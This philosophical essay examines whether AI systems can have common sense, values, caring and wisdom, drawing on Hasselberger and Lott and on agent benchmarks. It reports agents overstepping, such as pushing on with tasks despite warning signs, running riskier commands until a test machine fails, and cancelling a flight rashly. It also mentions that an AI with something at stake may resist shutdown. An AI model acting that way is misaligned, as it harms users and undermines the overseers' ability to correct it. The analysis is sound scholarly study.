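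Hasselberger claims that wisdom is common sense in excellent form, and quotes Coleridge's remark that what the world calls wisdom is an uncommon degree of common sense. One reason to doubt this is that the burning kitchen is an easy case, since a life is worth vastly more than an omelette. Deciding whether to leave a good job to nurse a dying parent is hard, because both goods are serious and one has to understand what each amounts to. Plenty of people never get the easy kind of decision wrong but are hopeless at the hard kind. Both kinds depend on judging what matters more, so it is reasonable to speak of one capacity. But skill at easy decisions may be little evidence of skill at hard ones, and a machine with ordinary common sense might be far from wise.

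The argument requires only that people with human-level intelligence have *some* of the judgment that wisdom perfects, so foolish but intelligent people are not counterexamples. A brilliant physicist who gambles away her savings and forgets her friends isn't wise, but we call her foolish because she is capable of better. She already has some of the judgment required, since she stops her lecture when a student faints and has never tried to sell her ring to buy eggs.

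Skilled people also have lapses. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report an image of a gorilla the size of a matchbook. Nobody concludes from this that radiologists have no sense of what matters, and we should be equally cautious about drawing that conclusion from a machine's lapses. The objection therefore fails, but it shows that the conclusion is modest, because human-level intelligence requires only about as much judgment as the physicist has, and the physicist is not very wise.

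### Having a value and acting in accordance with it

In discussing the attempt to align AI systems with human values, Hasselberger and Lott distinguish acting in accordance with a value from having it. A car that beeps at an unbuckled passenger acts in accordance with the value of safety because its designers wanted it to, but it doesn't have that value, as a mother does who checks her child's seat belt. They also deny that a chess program values winning, even though it steers towards winning in flexible and sometimes surprising ways. People, they argue, value a thing by grasping its worth in relation to other things in their lives. Omelettes, for example, are worth making for the sake of health, a shared breakfast or the pleasure of cooking well. A man who makes them while his house burns does not value them in this way, however many he makes.

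This may be too strict about people. A collector who neglects his family for his stamps surely values stamps, even if he values them too much. But unlike a chess program, he has something to neglect, and he knows what it is. Hasselberger and Lott conclude that special-purpose systems have no values, right or wrong, and that it is misleading to describe alignment as replacing wrong values with right ones.

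They also reject a plan in which engineers would first build a human-level intelligence without any particular values and then add the appropriate ones, because acting intelligently already involves treating some things as good and others as harmful. A machine with no values would have no reason to leave the kitchen, or to pay more attention to the smoke than to the wallpaper.

This need not contradict Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach a goal, which is again close to cleverness. Hasselberger and Lott can grant that such skill goes with any goal and still deny that it is all there is to human-level intelligence. Their argument also rules out only an intelligence with no values, not one with bad values, as the burglar shows,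 and bad values are what people who work on alignment fear most.

The way companies now build language models fits the argument fairly well. They first train a model on an enormous body of human writing, which is full of judgments about what is kind, dangerous or a waste of time, so this stage already involves values. Then they train it further to behave as they want, for instance with the ethical examples that Kutasov and colleagues used. This second stage can change a model's behavior a good deal, so developers can still work in two steps, as long as they think of the second as correcting values rather than introducing them.

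### Can behaviour settle the matter?

Hasselberger and Lott take no stand on whether anyone can build a wise machine. They ask, without answering, whether common sense requires a body, emotions or conscious experience, and whether building machines with this kind of intelligence would be ethical. Because they hold that a machine need not share our underlying mechanisms, their claim is much easier to test than Groff and Symons's, which rests on a metaphysics of powers. If a machine regularly stops, asks or changes course where a sensible person would, that counts in its favour, whatever mechanisms produce the behaviour.

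Behavioural tests still face two difficulties. First, intelligent engagement includes knowing *why* one is doing something, and a machine might leave the kitchen by something like reflex whenever an alarm sounds. Testers can check for this by varying the case, since a fire drill, burnt toast and a fire next door call for different responses, and a reflex would get some of them wrong. Second, a person's situation includes her own projects and relationships. Tests can show whether an assistant understands how a request fits into its user's life, but not whether the assistant has a life of its own. For Hasselberger and Lott, human valuing belongs to such a life, so the tests can settle only part of their claim.

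### General agents at work

AlphaZero is a poor guide to current AI. A general agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, search the web, send emails and run programs. Unlike AlphaZero, it can often find out about the fire.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and data analysis, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In July 2026 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model released that November. The scores are not strictly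 comparable because the set-ups differ. In the July round, for example, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Even so, the improvement over thirteen months is very large.

The index mainly measures efficient task-completion. A client has already decided that the job is worth doing, the brief contains the information needed, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. But a good logo is not a fixed result like checkmate. Mazeika and colleagues found that an agent could satisfy a detailed checklist and still produce poor design, so they had evaluators judge the work as a whole. Part of designing a good logo, as of being a good father, is working out what would count as success, and an agent that succeeds has done some of that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude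 Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That is a purer case of task-completion, because success means that a computer accepts every line.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested whether agents notice when they should not go ahead, which is much closer to intelligent engagement. They gave nine models 90 computer tasks that a sensible person would question. One was to post the contents of a text file as a comment on a man's post, and the file turned out to contain a death threat. Another was to create an impossibly large partition on a disk. Agents that failed at this sometimes tried riskier commands, until the test computer would no longer start. On average the models pursued the goal regardless in 80.8% of tasks, and the lowest rate was 63.3%, for Claude Opus 4. The researchers call one of the patterns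 "execution-first bias", meaning that an agent attends to how to do a task and neglects whether to do it, which is also the cook's mistake. But they had refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably brought out such behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a better design, with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single changed detail means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have refused or asked. Several models cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the instructions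 for rebooking contradicted each other.

On some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had seen the sign and went ahead anyway. These agents are fairer examples than AlphaZero because they had in effect been warned.

Liu and colleagues also found that the two skills were largely independent. A model that completed one version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other. This is some of the best evidence that Hasselberger and Lott's distinction marks a real difference between abilities in machines, because the two skills should rise together if intelligent engagement were just more task-completion. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model that is eager to act will finish more tasks and stop less often, however well it understands the situation. Models can also get better at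 holding back. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models improved at it by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back.

Holistic practical awareness also involves noticing what nobody has asked about. Shin gave models written radiology cases that contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. When asked for all significant findings, both reported it almost every time. The models could recognise the danger but often left it out when the request was narrow. One flagship model reported dangers reliably despite such requests. People make similar mistakes. When researchers asked twelve ophthalmologists to rule out melanoma, eleven missed signs of iron toxicity.

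*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants fewer distractions while reading. Agents turn off the background sounds but fail to restore them afterwards. They carry out the request but miss the user's wider situation, in which the change was meant to be temporary.

*LiveGeo* (2026) tests something closer to task-completion, since its agents have fixed geographical tasks and must keep up with changes in the world that affect those tasks. This is more the long-tail problem than a question of what is worth doing. Still, in more than a third of runs, the agents correctly reported the relevant changes and then made the wrong decision. They may just have struggled to combine several constraints, but the result fits Hasselberger and Lott's view that describing a situation correctly is not enough to know what to do in it.

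Intelligent engagement takes more than caution. A cook who left the house whenever the toast burned would show as little sense as one who stayed inside during a house fire. The failures listed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) include both continuing without making progress and giving up before the work is done.

These results suggest that current agents lack the common sense of a reliable adult. But the description of AlphaZero as blind to everything outside its task doesn't fit these agents, because an agent that tells the two versions apart in more than half of Liu and colleagues' pairs is responding to the situation some of the time. The newest models in that study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the one that scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. That score doesn't show whether the newer model is also better at knowing when to stop, because the agent ought to finish every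 project in the index.

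## Does wisdom require caring and a life of one's own?

An agent might one day pass every test of when to stop, ask or change course, even if nothing matters to it. Hasselberger's 2021 essay in The New Atlantis, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, gives a reason to think that such an agent would not understand human life: a being to whom nothing matters cannot judge what matters. Unlike the argument about rules, this one would apply however the machine learned.

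### More than detective work

The essay reviews *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur. Larson thinks AI researchers have neglected a kind of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. Deduction applies logical rules, as early AI programs did, and induction generalises from many cases, as machine learning does. Abduction is a guess at the best explanation of something puzzling. For example, in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", two killings baffle the police, who find money left in plain sight and a body stuffed up the chimney. The detective Dupin guesses that the killer was an orangutan. Larson holds that people make such guesses constantly, even when they recognise an azalea, and that nobody knows how to program a computer to make them.

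Hasselberger agrees that abduction is part of common sense but doubts that it is the core. A detective has a definite question to answer, and engineers could at least imagine training a system to answer such questions. But friendships and games of pretend with one's children have no solution. Two people who start talking to fill the silence in a lift may discover a shared interest and end up discussing a subject neither had in mind.

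Even with ordinary objects, the hard part is telling which facts are relevant. Hasselberger knows countless facts about his coffee mug, including that it played no part in the French Revolution. When a gust of wind lifts the papers on his desk, the only relevant fact is that the mug can serve as a paperweight. That fact is relevant only because he would mind losing his papers. Larson could call noticing it a quick abduction too, but no inference from facts about mugs and wind explains why Hasselberger would mind.

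### Love and guilt from the inside

People interpret one another with thick concepts such as betrayal. Someone who says that Iago betrays Othello reports that he deceives a man who trusts him, and also condemns the deception. Hasselberger's list also includes love, grief and longing, which name feelings more than judgments. He thinks all of these concepts combine thought, feeling and value.

In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. Othello kills her, learns the truth and kills himself. To understand the suicide as more than the next event in a sequence, a reader has to see that Othello loves Desdemona, or thinks he does, that bitterness and jealousy drive Iago's lies, and that Othello ends in grief and shame because he has destroyed something he cannot replace.

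Hasselberger gives two reasons why a system could not acquire concepts such as love, guilt and betrayal by learning to sort examples of behaviour into categories. First, we know them from the "inside". We understand why they matter because of how they affect our own lives, and someone with no idea of their emotional character could not fully learn what they mean. Second, these concepts have depth. A reader can ask whether Othello really loves Desdemona or is only infatuated, and ask again thirty years later with a better understanding of the question. No dataset contains a definitive answer because none exists.

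The point about depth is less convincing than the point about the inside. Students learn to discuss open questions partly by reading and hearing others discuss them, and a language model is trained on many such discussions. It can generate the observation that Othello says he loved Desdemona because she pitied him for the dangers he had been through, which sounds more like gratitude than love. So the argument depends mostly on whether understanding love requires having something of one's own at stake.

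Hasselberger quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Haugeland thought that understanding everyday English was no different in kind from appreciating literature, because ordinary conversation is also about lives in which things matter. He later argued that a model of human understanding would need a sense of itself as somebody with a whole life that it cares about. Hasselberger adds that an algorithm does not even care enough to find the world empty, as a depressed person does.

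### What has changed since 2021

The essay's descriptions of AI systems can be out of date without its argument about caring being wrong. One example, taken from Haugeland, is the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." People see at once that "it" refers to the raincoat and not the bathtub, and Hasselberger wrote that this was a real problem for AI. That was already doubtful in 2021. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that by 2019 language models had passed 90% accuracy on the challenge, a test made of similar sentences. Porada (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, found that models that did well on the challenge did relatively poorly on some pronouns in ordinary text that people consider easier. The challenge was therefore a poor guide to how well models handle pronouns in general, but models can now interpret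 sentences like the one about the raincoat.

Hasselberger also agreed with Larson that machine reading comprehension was "pitiful", and thought chatbots did well in Turing tests mainly through trickery. His example was Eugene Goostman, which in 2014 fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations by posing as a Ukrainian teenager who spoke English as a second language. Four years after the essay, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) described chatbots in *With Friends Like These* that talk about complex topics, tell jokes and refer to past events. Lemelin (2025) writes in *Haugeland's understanding* that language models score highly on exams that call for interpretation.

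Haugeland's remark was about logic-based programs that failed such tests, and Lemelin argues that it applies all the more to models that pass them. For Lemelin, caring is a condition of understanding anything at all, rather than an extra part that engineers could add to a system that otherwise works like ours. This position is consistent, but it is harder to support than it was in 2021. The failures of machines were then evidence that understanding requires caring, since a system that did not care seemed to get raincoats and *Othello* wrong. If a system that doesn't care can explain *Othello* well, then either explaining the play does not require caring, or it does not show understanding. Defenders of Haugeland have to choose the second option, and they can no longer support it by pointing to what machines get wrong about the play.

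### Does caring have to be felt?

In 2021 Hasselberger tied the understanding of thick concepts to felt emotion and to our physical and biological nature. In 2023 he and Lott left open whether wisdom requires felt emotion, and lack of feeling was only part of their reason for denying that special-purpose systems have values. In 2025 they discussed the body again, observing that a chatbot has no muscles to tense with anger and no pulse to quicken, but their main argument in that paper does not depend on this.

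These positions are hard to reconcile by saying that understanding grief takes feeling while having the sense to leave a burning kitchen does not, because a wise person needs both. Someone deciding whether to give up a job to nurse a dying parent needs to understand grief and guilt, so the 2021 view implies that a machine without feelings could not be wise. Hasselberger and Lott do not say whether Hasselberger has given up that view. The guarded position is easier to defend, because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine feels anything, but one can at least look for signs that it has priorities of its own.

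### Why a general intelligence would not be a tool

Hasselberger and Lott's *Why AGI could not be (just) a tool*, which the journal Inquiry accepted in December 2024, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with truly general intelligence at the human level. They argue that any such machine would be able to lead its own life, with its own purposes and an "integrated hierarchy of goals". Anyone who hopes to build AGI as a tool therefore faces a dilemma, because a mere tool would lack capacities essential to human intelligence, and a machine that had them would be more than a tool, even if it were extremely helpful.

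Their account of common sense suggests why they might think so, although this link is an inference. Someone who treats a fire as more important than an omelette, and her child as more important than her laptop, has priorities that extend to anything she might do. A machine that relied only on its user's priorities would have no way to rank something the user had never considered.

Hasselberger and Lott argue only that a general intelligence would have the *capacity* to lead its own life. A good private secretary seems to be a counterexample, because she spends her day ordering her employer's priorities and her own goals hardly affect her decisions. She can do this even in situations he did not foresee, as when she moves a board meeting so that he can see his daughter in the school play. Hasselberger and Lott can reply that she knows how to do this because she also leads a life of her own,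 and that she keeps the capacity to do so while she serves him, since she could resign. Aristotle made a related point when he called a slave a living tool and said that one cannot be friends with him as a slave, but that one can be friends with him as a human being.

This defends the argument but makes the dilemma less troubling for AI companies. A machine that did the secretary's work for millions of people would satisfy most of those who want AGI, even if it was not AGI in Hasselberger and Lott's sense. Having purposes of its own would matter more if the machine had to decide whether its goals were worth pursuing. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which interprets machine learning through Martin Heidegger's philosophy, argues that AI systems cannot challenge their own goals because they lack care. Today's agents do sometimes refuse a task halfway through, but they are then questioning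 a user's goal by standards that came from their training.

People's standards also come partly from outside them. As *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* points out, an agent can acquire new beliefs by itself, but its desires have to come from earlier desires or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. If natural selection can give a person desires that are truly her own, we can't conclude that a machine's desires aren't its own just because they came from outside.

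### A good of its own

The friendship paper discusses existing systems, including ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. The usual objection to calling a chatbot a friend is that it doesn't care about you. Lott and Hasselberger accept this, but argue that you also cannot be a friend to the chatbot. Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, likewise holds that language models can neither give nor receive care for another's own sake. In Lott and Hasselberger's account, friends want each other to do well, and not just as a means to something else. They know and welcome this about each other, and they do things together. Wanting something to do well for its own sake makes sense only if it has a good of its own, meaning that it can fare well or badly regardless of what anyone else wants from it.

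They explain this by comparing a rock, a car and a camel. If you split a rock, you get two rocks and harm nothing. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car and cyanide is bad for a camel, but whether a car is in good condition depends on what people want cars for. A camel's heart and lungs work to keep the camel alive, and a vet can understand them without knowing that people ride camels.

Lott and Hasselberger argue that even car collectors, who seem to care about cars for their own sake, care about a car's lines or history, which have no essential connection with whether it works. Rust, for example, can make a lovely pattern. If a man said he maintained a car purely for the car's sake, we would wonder whether he thought it was alive. Caring about something for its own sake involves a belief about it, as fear does. Someone who says a water bottle terrifies him, but that he sees nothing dangerous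 about it, is not afraid in the ordinary sense. So a user's affection for a chatbot, however intense, does not show that the user is its friend.

A Replika user might object that she loves the character, not the code. Lott and Hasselberger answer that the character is a tool too, because its makers designed it to meet human needs. They imagine Lamentbot, a program that plays a man in despair so that therapists can practise on him. A virus that made the man cheerful would break the program, even though he would be better off in the story.

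This example also counts against their answer. The man's welfare conflicts with the program's purpose, so the purpose cannot be what defines his welfare. Something made for a purpose can also have a good of its own. People breed gentle dogs for company, and Lott and Hasselberger agree that such dogs are not mere tools. Their better reply is in a footnote about Harry Potter, where they say that a fictional character has only a fictional good. Nobody needs to rescue the man in despair, because he does not exist. That reply works for every chatbot character unless something in the machine really has the states the character describes.

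If Lott and Hasselberger are right, people who use companion apps may develop less practical wisdom. Close friendships require patience, honesty and forgiveness, and strengthen these virtues over time. A companion app has no good of its own, so a relationship with it can't require these virtues, and its user gets less practice in working out what is good for somebody else.

### Could engineers build a machine that cares?

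Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a mother cares about her son because her inner states make her notice dangers to him before other things, give up sleep and money for him, and become unable to think straight when he is missing. Anything whose inner states did all of this would also care, even if it ran on silicon. Hasselberger and Lott allow practical intelligence to run on any material and count valuing things as part of it, so it would be odd for them to hold that valuing depends on what a being is made of.

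An Aristotelian can reply that it also matters whose good the system serves. A camel's hunger serves the camel, while a chatbot's show of concern serves its user and its maker. Jaeger (2023) gives a biological version of this reply in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Jaeger argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms cannot set their own goals.

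But self-maintenance is also a matter of how a system is organised, so a functionalist can accept that caring requires it. *Desire homuncularism* takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real caring" and looks for a scientific account on which such caring requires more than the kind of purpose a hammer or a thermostat has. Self-maintenance is not enough for caring, since a cactus maintains itself without caring about anything. Whatever else caring requires, the Aristotelian reply gives no reason to think engineers could never build it.

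Others expect machines to care or to have lives of their own. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) replies to Haugeland that "we might make computers give a damn". *Will AI Be Alive?*, in The New Atlantis, uses Aristotle to argue that AGI with a body would be a form of life in a partial but real sense, and that people should be its stewards. Lott and Hasselberger do not rule this out, since they leave open whether only living things have a good of their own.

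There may be good reasons not to build a machine that cares about its goals. *Desire homuncularism* notes that an AI that is indifferent to its goals is easier to shut down safely than one with something at stake, which is more likely to fight for its goals. If wisdom requires caring, the machines that are easiest to control will not be wise.

### Judging other people's lives

The friendship paper does not discuss wisdom. It implies that chatbots lack wisdom only if we add the premise that a being must have a good of its own to judge well about the good of others. Two of the paper's examples count against this premise. Lott and Hasselberger describe a heartless vet who gives animals excellent care purely for the money, so he judges correctly what is good for a camel without caring about the camel. Iago understands Othello's love and fears well enough to destroy him.

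A defender can answer that both men have lives of their own. The vet knows what pain is, and Iago has felt jealousy himself. The vet's task is also fairly narrow. If a family asked him whether to put down an old dog that their son could not bear to lose, his indifference might affect his advice.

People often show good judgment about lives unlike their own. A celibate priest may give good advice about a marriage, and courts exclude judges who have a stake in the case. But the priest and the judge have had a great deal at stake elsewhere, so their examples don't show how well someone who had never had anything at stake would judge. Language models may be the first real test of this. They learn from the writing of people who cared about things, so a model that has never felt guilt can still learn that guilt often outlasts an apology. No argument about caring can settle in advance how good a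 model's advice is, but people can check it.

Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from *synesis*, often translated as "understanding", the ability to judge well when someone else describes a practical matter. A wise person also knows what to do, deliberates well about what is good for herself, and wants the right things. By this definition, a machine with no desires and no life to lead could have excellent understanding but not wisdom. Hasselberger does not draw this distinction in the 2021 essay, but it would let him admit that a chatbot gives good advice and still deny that it is wise.

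The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who had normal intelligence but very little emotion after a brain tumour and surgery to remove it. Elliot did well on tests about what to do in imagined social and moral situations, but he made ruinous decisions in his own life and could not keep a job. This fits Aristotle's distinction, since Elliot could still judge cases that other people described but could no longer manage his own affairs. The case is limited evidence about machines, because Elliot had decades of ordinary feeling to draw on when he took the tests. It does suggest that a lack of caring would do less harm in a chatbot that answers questions than in an agent that runs someone's affairs for a month, because the agent has to notice for itself what needs attention.
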